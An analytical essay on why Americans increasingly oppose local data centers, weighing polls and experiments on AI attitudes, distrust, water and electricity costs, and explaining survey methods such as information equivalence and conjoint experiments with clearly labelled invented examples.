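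The effect may be stronger in surveys, where people answer quickly. In another experiment, the same researchers gave some Australian students about five seconds for each rating and let others take as long as they liked. For chemical plants, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.10 among students without a time limit and −0.62 among those with one.

These experiments don't show that dislike of AI comes before worry about water. The Oregon students received information about safety, which changed how they felt about nuclear power and, in turn, what they believed about its benefits. In the same way, a man who reads about a dry well near a data center could start to worry about water, come to dislike data centers as a result, and then, through a halo effect, doubt that they create jobs.

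Americans became more negative about data centers between January and August 2026 on every effect that the Pew Research Center measured. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share who called them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. The share who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, for the quality of life of people nearby from 30% to 49%, for local jobs from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%.

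A halo effect would produce this pattern, since people who had come to dislike data centers would also think worse of them on jobs and taxes. But people learning more about data centers could also produce it. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers in January. Pew counted these people in the total without recording a view from them, so the "mostly bad" share could rise on every question as they formed opinions, without anyone becoming more hostile. In January, people who had heard a lot were already more negative on all five questions than people who had heard a little. On energy costs, 67% of those who had heard a lot said "mostly bad", compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

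Distrust is a further problem because it may cause both the beliefs and the opposition. A woman who thinks technology companies lie to towns will expect the worst about bills and noise, and will oppose the project even if she turns out to be wrong about both. When a survey doesn't measure distrust, the regression adds part of distrust's effect to the beliefs that go along with it. In the invented town, the bill gap grew from 18 to 36 points when the comparison left out expectations about the town. The extra 18 points were the effect of those expectations (30 points) multiplied by how much more common they were among people who expected higher bills (60 percentage points, or 0.6). Distrust could inflate the quality-of-life coefficient in the same way. If it lowered support by 40 points and were 50 percentage points more common among people who expected the town to get worse, it would account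 for 20 of the coefficient's 30 points.

### Views of AI and technology companies

Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026) is one of the most direct attempts to link opposition to data centers with opinions of AI. In May 2026, the consulting firm surveyed 6,872 registered voters, with extra interviews in five states where companies are building data centers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* reports as the main result that people's views of AI and big technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than whether they lived near a data center.

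That comparison is a weak test, though, because living near a data center predicts very little. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that, in a January survey of 8,512 adults, people who live within five miles of an existing or planned data center and people who don't had similar views about the effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs. Almost any opinion would probably predict opposition better than distance does. To show that the backlash is about AI, Milltown would have to compare how well views of AI and worries about bills and water predict opposition. In its own survey, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills and 59% said that corporations would take most of the gains from AI (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*).

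Commentators have also argued that opponents who don't live near data centers must be objecting to something else. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to the projects, told Bove that people without a data center nearby object because they see the buildings as the embodiment of AI, and that "what they oppose is AI."

The evidence on distance counts against the idea that most opponents are reacting to noise or construction they have experienced. It is of little use for judging concerns about electricity costs, because a utility's customers can share the cost of new power lines and plants, and a household 40 miles away may pay the same higher rate as one next door. Pew's five-mile circle is also too wide to isolate people who can hear the fans. And 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, so people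 who live near an existing data center may have had a different experience from what a farm town now expects.

Milltown's result has the same weaknesses as Ansolabehere's. People angry about their bills may come to dislike AI because of data centers, so their opinion of AI could result from their opposition. A general suspicion of large companies could also produce both. The coverage doesn't give the size of the difference or what the analysts held constant.

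*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) provides a more useful comparison, though on a different AI question. It examined support for military AI among 9,000 people in nine countries, with all the main measures on a common scale. The coefficient for believing that AI in general brings benefits was 0.63, while the one for principled opposition was −0.02, with a published uncertainty range that included zero. General opinion of AI can therefore predict support much better than a specific objection to one use of it. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more in favor of military AI when their other views were held constant (a coefficient of 0.13). A halo effect could inflate the coefficient for benefits too, but the study at least compares general opinion with another reason for objecting rather than with distance.

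### Opposition rose while views of AI stayed flat

Researchers can learn more by interviewing the same people twice, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did in February–March and June–July 2026. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, and that 1,241 of the 1,330 people in the first survey also took the second. Among those who took both, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which is well within chance.

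The center also broke both answers down by how much people used AI in the previous month, and by party and age.

| Group | Oppose local data centers, spring | Summer | Expect AI's impact to be negative, spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49% | 61% | 42% | 39% |
| No AI use | 53% | 64% | 46% | 54% |
| Light use | 48% | 60% | 47% | 40% |
| Heavy use | 48% | 60% | 34% | 29% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 45% | 41% |
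| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 38% | 36% |
| Under 30 | 58% | 70% | 53% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 41% | 57% | 32% | 30% |

Heavy users of AI were far more optimistic about it than non-users, but they opposed data centers almost as often. Fewer of them were strongly opposed, at 41% in the summer compared with 51% of non-users. Republicans and people over 65 had two of the largest increases in opposition, although both groups became slightly less negative about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also reports that people's use of AI in the first survey didn't predict their opposition in the second.

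AI pessimism can explain only part of the opposition to local data centers. In the summer, 61% of adults opposed them and 39% expected AI to be bad for the country. Even if every pessimist was an opponent, at least 22% of adults, more than a third of opponents, were against data centers without being pessimistic about AI overall. In the spring, that minimum was only 7% of adults. Some of the opponents who weren't pessimistic overall may still have had a specific worry about AI, since 69% of adults expected it to harm privacy.

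*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) did find a link between AI use and support for data centers. In its December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters, moderate and heavy users of AI were 20% more supportive of a local data center and 20% less likely to oppose one. The survey question described a huge data center that trains AI models and gave figures for its water and electricity use, while the Annenberg question asked only about "new data centers in your area". Opinions of AI may affect the answer more when the question mentions AI. Timing could also explain the difference between the surveys. In the spring, Annenberg found that 26% of heavy users and 18% of non-users supported local data centers, and by the summer that eight-point gap had narrowed to six.

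General concern about AI didn't grow over the months that Annenberg covered, which is a problem for some explanations of the backlash against data centers. Seb Wride, head of research at the polling firm Public First, said in August that the rise in opposition was "reflecting growing concern about AI in general", according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). If growing concern had caused the rise, light users' opposition should have fallen, since their view of AI improved by seven points, but it rose by 12.

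Wride could reply that Annenberg measured the wrong kind of concern, because it asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years and people's worries about AI could grow in other ways. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that found Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year. But that finding does little to separate concern about AI from concern about water and electricity, because most people who worry about AI's environmental impact are probably thinking of the data centers.

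The Annenberg surveys also began after more than two-thirds of the fall in support for data centers that Change Research measured. Its polls found 65% support for building them across the country in March 2025, 45% in December and 36% in April 2026. Opinions of AI could have worsened during 2025 and then leveled off, while opposition to data centers followed more slowly.

### How a steady opinion can feed a rising one

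Flat opinions of AI count against the idea that Americans turned on data centers because they were turning on AI, since something that stays the same can't by itself explain a change. But AI could still be relevant, because news about data centers could have given people who already disliked AI something specific to oppose.

For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 people are pessimistic about AI throughout the year. Each pessimist opposes data centers after learning that companies are building them to run AI, and the other 600 people never oppose them. In March, half of the pessimists have learned this, so 200 people are opposed. By July, three-quarters have learned it, so 300 are opposed. Opposition has risen by ten percentage points with no change in anyone's opinion of AI, but it wouldn't have risen without the pessimists.

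Opposition to data centers could rise even if pessimism about AI stayed flat, because there are many pessimists who could come to oppose them. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and about two-thirds opposed new data centers in the country. But other steady attitudes could also lead to rising opposition. People who have long worried about the cost of living could hear that data centers raise bills, and people who have long distrusted big companies could hear about a secret deal with their county.

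These explanations make different predictions about whose views change. If the news raised opposition by activating pessimism about AI, opposition should have risen most among pessimists. The Annenberg table gives some evidence against this. In the summer, 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users were pessimistic about AI, but opposition rose by 11 points among non-users and 12 among heavy users. This evidence is fairly weak because AI use is a rough measure of opinion of AI, people can move between the groups, and the summer survey had only 253 non-users, which gives a margin of error of about eight points.

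The center could run a better test with the interviews it already has. Its published tables divide people by party, age and AI use, but it could also divide the 1,241 repeat respondents by what they thought of AI in March and compare how much opposition rose in each group by July. A rise of 20 points among pessimists and five among optimists, for example, would support the idea that the news activated existing opinions of AI. Equal rises would suggest that the news acted on something else. The analysts would have to account for pessimists who were already opposed in March, since they could not add to the rise.

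Even a large difference would leave another explanation open, because people who distrust technology companies are probably gloomier about AI as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary what they ask about rather than compare people who already differ, for instance by randomly choosing whether to describe a data center or a warehouse to each person.

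## Comparing data centers with other facilities and changing the label

If people oppose a data center because of its noise or water use, they should oppose any other building that makes the same noise and uses the same water. Researchers can check this by describing different buildings to different people, or by describing one building and changing its purpose or owner. If opposition changes while the burden on the neighborhood stays the same, the burden can't be the whole reason for it. But researchers control only the words people read, and someone who reads "warehouse" will picture different traffic, jobs and noise from someone who reads "data center".

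### The University of Virginia experiment

Cole claims that the backlash isn't about data centers, based on an experiment with four facilities. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute recruited a politically representative sample of 809 American adults and randomly assigned each to a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Participants said how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home. Because assignment was random, the four groups should be alike on average in politics, income and views of technology, which a regression can't guarantee.

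The institute chose the other three facilities because each resembles a data center in some ways but not others. A warehouse makes people think of Amazon, a big technology company, but it uses fewer resources and brings more permanent jobs. A nuclear plant has obvious hazards and no link to Big Tech. A landfill takes up land, but it's easy to see why a town needs one.

People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and they preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. They also estimated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers had the lowest ratings for local benefits, but their ratings for national benefits were close to those of nuclear plants. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. People's acceptance of a facility depended largely on what they thought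 it would do for their town.

People wrote down what came to mind before any list of reasons could influence them. A third of those who read about a warehouse mentioned jobs, all of them favorably. Among those who read about a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. If the four groups were about equal in size, that 15% is roughly 30 people, six of them skeptical. People who read about a nuclear plant mostly wrote about safety.

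The institute also measured trust in the company behind the project by asking how likely it was to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead. People rated data center developers worst and warehouse builders best. Cole concludes that distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government drives the opposition. The UVA National Security Institute goes further on its website, describing people as "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," researcher Maura Austin said in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*.

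### Whether people were judging AI

The argument that AI makes data centers unpopular works by elimination. Warehouses also bring Big Tech to mind, and people like them, so a general dislike of Big Tech can't explain why data centers do so badly. But the two buildings differ in jobs and resource use as well as in their link to AI, and the experiment changed all of these at once. Cole describes the new villain as AI infrastructure that is "taking land and resources without offering jobs", which combines AI with the local complaints. To isolate AI, the institute would have needed to ask about either a building that people link to AI but that uses few resources, such as an AI company's offices, or a data center that has nothing to do with AI.

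Random assignment also limits what distrust can explain. Each of the four groups should have contained about the same number of people who distrust the federal government, so the amount of that distrust can't be why data centers did worse than nuclear plants. Distrust could be the reason only if distrustful people apply it more to data centers than to other projects. The same is true of anxiety about AI. Random assignment doesn't equalize ratings of the developers, because each group rated a different kind of company. But Cole thinks people see data center developers as opportunistic because the developers don't bring local benefits. If so, this distrust comes from a specific expectation about the town, not a diffuse attitude, and a developer could reduce it by bringing benefits. The ratings could also come from a halo effect.

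People who expect few jobs are right, too. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), a data center often needs only 20 to 50 staff once it is running, and tax breaks cost Virginia and Georgia more than a billion dollars in revenue over a year. A resident who judges every project by what her town will get from it has enough reason to reject a data center without any opinion about AI. Ansolabehere, who compared four projects in the survey behind his regression, told the Salata Institute that people judge data centers like other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens".

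Local benefits don't explain everything either. People expected more of them from a landfill than from a data center but still liked the landfill least, so they must have weighed the burdens too. In a separate June survey of 3,200 adults, the institute asked whether people would favor a local data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology". Although the question mentioned AI, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" to explain their view, the University of Virginia reports. "Water" and "power" were the two most common words among both Republicans and Democrats.

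Each group in the experiment had about 200 people, so chance alone could shift the gap between two facilities by ten points. But other pollsters have confirmed the most striking result. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* reports that Gallup found seven in ten people opposed to a nearby data center and 53% opposed to a nearby nuclear plant.

### Ten projects in one ranking

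Public First asked 2,007 adults in August 2026 about ten kinds of local development for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building more data centers. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports on a similar question that Public First asked for POLITICO in January, about projects within three miles of people's homes. Six of the projects were on both lists.

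| Project | Support, January | Support, August | Oppose, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing | not asked in this form | 58% | 15% |
| Road or highway | 53% | 48% | 18% |
| Solar farm | not asked | 47% | 22% |
| Warehouse | 50% | 44% | 23% |
| Wind farm | not asked | 43% | 22% |
| Train station | 45% | 43% | 25% |
| Shopping mall | 49% | 42% | 26% |
| Office complex | not asked | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 36% | 35% | 33% |
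| Data center | 37% | 26% | 46% |

In January, people were about as willing to live near a data center as near a power plant. By August, support had fallen by 11 points for the data center and by one point for the power plant. Support for the other four projects on both lists fell by two to seven points, so a small part of the data center's drop could come from a change in the wording or lower support for construction in general, but the rest is specific to data centers.

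ITIF describes data centers as Americans' least favored form of development, but that ranking depends on the list, and most of the ten items are things local people would use, like homes, roads and shops. In the Virginia experiment, the landfill did worse than the data center. When ITIF asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center.

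Seb Wride, who partly attributed the rise in opposition to growing concern about AI, also said that people's views of how data centers affect local areas had changed starkly in six months, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*. Between January and July, more people came to believe that data centers raise electricity bills and deplete the water supply. Growing concern about either AI or local harm would push data centers down the ranking, so the ranking can't show which one caused the drop.

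### The same company, a different building

Masley tests the idea that people oppose data centers as a way to attack technology companies. If so, he argues, they should dislike the companies about as much as the data centers and oppose the companies' other buildings too. Neither seems to be true. Among Americans, 5% strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft, 8% of Amazon and 22% of Meta. But even Meta's supporters outnumber its critics by 13 points, whereas opponents of data centers outnumber supporters by 60 points.

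Amazon's warehouses are an even better test, because anyone who wanted to weaken Amazon's hold on daily life would start by blocking them. Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings* reported a June 2026 poll in which voters overwhelmingly supported a hypothetical Amazon distribution center in their community, along with car and steel factories. They solidly opposed both digital data centers and AI data centers, and ranked the AI data center below a nuclear plant.

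Masley's evidence is strong against the idea that opposition to data centers is deliberate retaliation, but weaker against the idea that it comes from distrust. Someone can like Amazon's deliveries and still doubt what its lawyers tell the county about groundwater. A favorability rating mostly measures people's experience as customers, while the Virginia ratings of opportunism come closer to measuring what they expect of a company as a neighbor. Masley accepts that people want technology companies regulated more, but suspects they would want the same for almost any large industry.

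A warehouse also gives its neighbors jobs and faster deliveries, which could explain its popularity. Masley finds this explanation odd because people who resent a company's influence would hardly welcome a building that brings the company further into their lives. This is a good answer about people who resent Amazon's influence, but it doesn't apply to people who just want to know what their town will get.

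Voters in Echelon's poll supported a chip factory by a 14-point margin, the most puzzling result for any building in the poll. Chip factories use a lot of water and make the hardware that AI runs on, so neither water use nor a connection to AI is enough to turn voters against a project. Perhaps jobs outweigh both, or perhaps few voters think of water or AI when they hear "chip manufacturing plant".

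### The same building, a different purpose

Masley also acknowledges that an "AI data center" polls meaningfully worse than a traditional one, which doesn't fit his view so well. Public First measured this gap in its August poll by asking whether people would support building more of certain facilities in the country.

| Facility | Support | Oppose | Support minus opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
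| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Offices for an American company's new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centers to train AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support for data centers was 20 points lower when they were described as training AI rather than supporting banking and streaming. It was 26 points lower among people who planned to vote Democratic and 13 points lower among Republicans, who still favored AI data centers by 46% to 24%. Among the youngest adults, net support fell from 16 points to minus 7.

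Responses to the AI laboratory are the best evidence here that some people object to AI itself. People were less keen on an office for AI than on a data center for banking, even though an office uses far less water and electricity, so noise and water can't explain the difference.

Location matters about as much as purpose. In the same poll, a data center in people's own community, with no purpose given, had a balance of −20, 18 points worse than AI data centers somewhere in the country. If people were judging only AI, they would have little reason to mind a nearby data center with no stated purpose more than one that trains AI models elsewhere. But the two questions differ in more than location, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide to its effect.

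### What people assume when they read "AI"

The label comparison has a problem that political scientists have studied in surveys about war. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments that describe a country developing nuclear weapons, tell some people that it is a democracy and others that it isn't, and ask whether they would support attacking it. People told it is a democracy are also more likely to picture a country in Europe, so if they are less willing to attack, the reason could be its form of government or its location.

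*Information equivalence* is the condition that rules this out. It holds when changing one thing in a survey question does not change what respondents assume about other things. Dafoe and colleagues write it as

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every person i

where Z is the version of the question and Bᵢ is what person i believes about the background features of the scenario. Random assignment doesn't guarantee it. Chance makes the two groups of people alike, but not the two countries they imagine.

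Dafoe and colleagues suggest predicting the problem by assuming that people know roughly which things go together in the real world and guess accordingly. On this assumption, the word "AI" would lead people to picture a larger data center. Masley notes that the enormous new data centers are mostly for AI and are often orders of magnitude larger than traditional ones.

Suppose a group of people have no feelings about AI, but think 10% of ordinary data centers and 60% of AI data centers are gigantic. Of these people, 80% would oppose a data center they knew was gigantic, and 30% would oppose one they knew wasn't. Asked about an ordinary data center, 35% oppose it (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%). Asked about an AI data center, 60% do (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). The AI label adds 25 points of opposition only because people think AI data centers are more likely to be gigantic.

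The label "online banking" also brings assumptions with it. Most people use online banking, and a data center that holds their photos and accounts may seem more useful to them than one that trains AI models. People who know little about data centers have to rely on such labels even more. In POLITICO's January poll, roughly a quarter of people either didn't know what a data center was or were wrong about its main function, and some thought it was a place where the public can play virtual reality games. The nearest dispute may also affect what people picture. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose some 1,500 planned data centers, for reasons that can differ from town to town.

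Researchers can look for the problem with a *placebo test*. They ask people about things the label shouldn't affect and check whether the two groups answer alike. For the "AI" label, they could ask how close people think the site is to homes, or whether they think the county is already short of water. If people who read "AI" are more likely to say the county is short of water, the label is conveying more than the building's purpose. Dafoe and colleagues found that only 14% of the scenario experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

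Size is a harder case than drought because AI leads companies to build bigger data centers. A developer predicting how a town will react to an AI data center should include the reaction to its size, but researchers who want to find out whether people object to AI itself have to remove the effect of size.

### Naming President Trump

The January poll for POLITICO changed who was behind the data centers, and its wording had the same problem of carrying several meanings. Half of the 2,093 adults supported a plan to build more data centers in the country. Plautz and Marshall report that support was lower for a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. It fell from 49% to 28% among Kamala Harris voters and from 36% to 15% among undecided voters. Women's support fell by 15 points and men's by 12.

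The building's practical burden was the same in both versions, so part of this opposition must have another cause. But the second version added both the president and AI models. Barry Rabe, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told POLITICO that both labels carry political baggage. He thought Trump's name mattered most to Democrats and undecided voters, because their support fell furthest.

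In the August poll, support fell by 12 points among Democratic voters and by eight among Republicans when Public First changed a data center's purpose from banking to AI without mentioning the president. Democrats react more strongly to AI on its own, so a larger drop among Democrats doesn't show that they were reacting to Trump. Public First could have separated the two effects by asking four versions of the question, mentioning Trump, AI, both or neither.

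Even then, an effect of Trump's name would show only that reminding people of him in a poll can turn them against data centers. The same people may not have been thinking of him when they signed a petition against one the week before. This caution also applies to the word "AI", but less strongly, because so much of the news about data centers already mentions AI.

### Separating the label from the size

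A better experiment would tell people how large the building is, so that they don't have to guess. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some people a piece of information and withholding it from others. For data centers, researchers would randomly divide people into four groups. Two would read about a data center for banking and photo storage, and two about one for AI. In each pair, one group would learn nothing more, while the other would read the same floor area, daily water use, electricity demand, effect on bills and number of staff. The results might look like this, in invented figures:

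| What people read about the building | Support if it is for banking and photos | Support if it is for AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its purpose only | 44% | 28% | 16 points |
| Its purpose, size, resource use and staff | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

The six-point gap in the bottom row is what Acharya and colleagues call the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of the label when everyone has the same facts about the building. The other ten points are the *intervention effect*, the part of the gap that disappears when researchers supply those facts. On these figures, most of the penalty for AI would come from what people assumed about the building. If the bottom gap were also 16 points, the Virginia institute's interpretation would look much stronger. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group, compared with about 200 in the Virginia experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting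 a ten-point difference between the gaps.

The remaining six points might include reactions to things other than AI. Dafoe and colleagues found that supplying details corrects people's assumptions about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. They also found that asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. People who read "AI" might still assume that the developer will expand the site later, or that it negotiated in secret. So the researchers should also ask everyone afterward what they pictured, including how big the building was, since some people won't believe the figures.

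Dafoe and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to write a scenario in which chance decides the feature of interest. Suppose a county has approved a building and set legal limits on its water, power and noise. A bank and an AI company then offer the same rent, and the owner draws lots. Half of the respondents read that the bank won, and half that the AI company did. Because the building and its limits came before the tenant, respondents learn nothing new about either from who won. In their experiments, such scenarios tended to reduce differences between groups in all of people's background beliefs.

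The story is a little strange, and some people may react to the lottery or the owner. Others may suspect that an AI company would get the county to raise the limits once it moved in. The researchers would have to ask about this suspicion directly, because it combines distrust of the company and the county with worry about water. Testing other features too, such as the owner, the location and payments to residents, would take a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once.

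## Conjoint experiments

A *conjoint experiment* is a survey in which people judge descriptions whose features a computer varies at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. Market researchers have used conjoints since the 1970s, for example to learn whether car buyers care more about price or mileage. Political scientists later used them to study how people choose between candidates, immigrants and policies. They suit the dispute over data centers because respondents only have to choose, without explaining their reasons, and researchers infer what matters from a large number of choices.

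### From a list of features to a choice

To run a conjoint on data centers, researchers would list the features that might matter and a few values for each. A hypothetical study could use five features: daily water use (50,000 or 1 million gallons), the effect on household electricity bills (none or $10 a month), the operator (a local company or a national technology company), the purpose (banking and photo storage or training AI models) and the number of permanent jobs (40 or 150). Two values for each feature give 32 possible data centers. A computer picks each value at random to build two of them, and respondents read that companies have proposed both for their county.

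| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | 50,000 gallons a day | 1 million gallons a day |
| Household electricity bills | $10 a month higher | No change |
| Operator | National technology company | Local company |
| Purpose | Training AI models | Banking and photo storage |
| Permanent jobs | 40 | 150 |

Respondents choose the proposal they prefer, then say whether the county should approve each one. The computer generates another pair and they repeat both steps, often five times or more.

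A man who tells pollsters that water is his main objection has a reason to prefer Proposal A, even though a technology company would run it and use it for AI. If he chooses B, that is only weak evidence that his concern about water is a pretext, because B also offers lower bills and more jobs. But over thousands of choices, the computer pairs every value of each feature with every value of the others, so these other differences cancel out. The landowner who talked about the aquifer at the hearing would have no board to persuade in this experiment, and he could keep up his pretext only by choosing proposals he likes less.

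Conjoints may also help reveal reasons people are embarrassed to admit. When two proposals differ in five ways, someone who rejects one because of who runs it can tell himself, or an interviewer, that he rejected it because of its effect on jobs. Yusaku Horiuchi, Zachary Markovich and Teppei Yamamoto tested this in 2022 with surveys about the environment and about candidates for Congress. They compared ordinary conjoints with versions in which only the sensitive feature differed, and found signs that the ordinary kind reduces sensitivity bias considerably. They called the result exploratory.

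### The average marginal component effect

Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), defined the number that most political scientists now report from a conjoint. The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the average change in support when one feature of a description is changed and the others vary as they do in the survey. For water use it is

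AMCE = Σ p(c) × [S(1 million, c) − S(50,000, c)]

where c is a combination of the other features, p(c) is the share of descriptions that have that combination, and S is the share of people who would approve the data center described. When people choose between two proposals, the average also runs over the features of the rival proposal.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this smaller version of the invented study varies only water use and purpose. Each cell gives the share of people who would approve that data center.

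| | Banking and photo storage | Training AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 gallons a day | 56% | 30% |
| 1 million gallons a day | 32% | 22% |

Higher water use lowers approval by 24 points if the data center is for banking and by 8 if it is for AI. The computer shows both purposes equally often, so the AMCE of water is the average of the two effects, −16 points. The same calculation for purpose gives −18. With five features, an analyst can find the AMCE of water without filling in all 32 cells, by taking average approval over every description that mentions 1 million gallons (27% here) and subtracting the average over every description that mentions 50,000 (43%).

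Hainmueller and colleagues showed that this subtraction gives the right answer under three assumptions. The first is that people's answers don't depend on the pairs they saw earlier. This would fail if people found a $10 increase outrageous because they had just read about a data center with no effect on bills. Analysts can check this by comparing answers to the first pair with answers to later ones. The second is that people don't favor whichever proposal is on the left, which analysts can check by comparing results for left and right proposals. The third is that the features are assigned at random, which the computer does.

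Some random combinations make no sense, so Hainmueller's group excluded doctors with hardly any schooling from an experiment on immigration. To estimate an attribute's effect after such exclusions, the analyst has to compare only descriptions that could have had either value of that attribute. Respondents might also get bored and stop reading, although Kirk Bansak and colleagues gave respondents as many as 30 choices in a row and found that the estimated effects changed surprisingly little.

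None of these assumptions concerns what people imagine about anything missing from the table. A conjoint gives more detail than a one-line question does, but people may still guess at whatever it leaves out, so information equivalence can fail here too.

### What the results would mean for the proxy question

The four percentages in the table imply exactly five groups of people, assuming that everyone in the invented study has a fixed rule for which data centers to accept and that nobody prefers higher water use or objects only to the combination of AI and water.

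| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept all four versions | 22% |
| Refuse only because of high water use | 8% |
| Refuse only because of AI | 10% |
| Refuse because of either one | 16% |
| Refuse all four versions | 44% |

Water use is enough to make 24% of people refuse a data center, and AI is enough for 26%. The AMCE of water is smaller, at 16 points, because people in the fourth group respond to water only when the data center isn't for AI. Cutting the water use of an AI data center would gain a developer only 8 points of approval, and switching the same building from AI to banking would gain 10. Doing both would gain 34. Tests that remove one harm at a time miss the fourth group, but a conjoint can find them because it also includes versions with both removed.

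If opponents mentioned water only as a cover for objections to AI, approval would hardly depend on the water figure once the table also gave the building's purpose. A large water effect would therefore be evidence that water is a real reason for many people's opposition. The effect could still overstate concern about water itself, because a million gallons a day also suggests a huge building with many diesel generators.

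A large operator effect would be evidence that distrust lies behind some complaints, because identical buildings put the same burden on neighbors whoever owns them. But it wouldn't prove that the complaints are proxies. People may think a local company is more likely to keep its promise about water use, in which case they care about both the water and the company, and distrust makes them expect worse harm. Or they may think a local company's profits will stay in the county. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking people afterward how much water they expect each building to actually use.

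Opposition that stays high even for the best version is the hardest result to interpret. In the example, 44% refuse every data center, including the one for banking, so they aren't responding to AI. They could be thinking of noise, which wasn't in the table, or of the farmland under the building, or they may not believe the table. Commentators who assume that anyone no concession would satisfy is secretly opposed to AI would be wrong about all of the 44%. The people in the example who do object to AI would accept at least one data center.

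### When people have to pick one

Many conjoints only ask which of two proposals people prefer, with no way to reject both, which hides the 44%. If two AI data centers differed only in water use, those people would presumably pick the one that uses less, as would almost everyone else. Water use would then seem decisive, although using less water raises approval of an AI data center by only 8 points. A forced choice can thus make a stated reason look like a strong influence on approval when it only determines which of two unwelcome data centers people dislike less.

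The average in a forced choice also doesn't measure how popular the options are. Respondents must choose one of the two, so the average description wins 50% of the time whether people love them all or hate them all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint on AI policy, shows the difference this makes. Its 14,239 participants each judged 18 policies, six each for workplaces, policing and warfare. The policies varied in their objective, in whether they relied on technology firms and in whether they applied internationally.

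| Feature of the policy | All areas | Workplaces | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its objective is safety | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| It relies on technology firms | −2.9 | −0.6 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| It is international | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

These are AMCEs in percentage points. Added together, they imply that people would choose the least popular kind of policy about 41% of the time and the most popular kind about 59% of the time. The same respondents also rated the policies on a seven-point scale of support, where the least popular kind scored about 4.5 and the most popular about 4.8. Both scores are above the midpoint, so people mildly supported even the policies they tended to pass over. The 41% therefore doesn't show that most people reject the least popular kind. With data centers, forced choices would probably mislead in the opposite direction, because the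 winners would include many projects that most residents would vote down.

Relying on technology firms reduced support for a policy by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but the 0.6-point drop in workplaces is within chance. Diffuse distrust of these companies should have reduced support in all three areas. In each area, the policy's objective affected support far more than reliance on the firms did. People seem to judge technology firms by the job they would be doing, much as voters welcome Amazon's warehouses but not its data centers.

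Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a "neither" option or by asking about approval of each proposal, as the invented study does. They can also publish *marginal means*, the average approval of all descriptions with a given value. Thomas Leeper, Sara Hobolt and James Tilley recommended these in 2020 for comparing groups, because they don't depend on a baseline. An AMCE is a difference from a baseline, so the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' AMCEs can grow, vanish or change sign depending on which value analysts pick as the baseline.

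### How wide a range to show

The size of an effect depends on the values the researchers chose. Suppose approval falls by 1.5 points for every dollar added to a monthly bill. If the table offers no change or a $10 increase, bills have an effect of −15 points, about the same as water in the example. With a $2 increase the effect is −3, and bills look trivial. With a $30 increase it is −45, and bills look like the dominant concern, even though people's attitudes are the same in all three studies.

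Some data centers withdraw thousands of times as much water as others. An organization could therefore make water look unimportant by comparing 40,000 gallons with 60,000, or important by comparing the lowest and highest withdrawals. A conjoint's ranking of concerns is believable only if the values it uses match what developers propose in the area.

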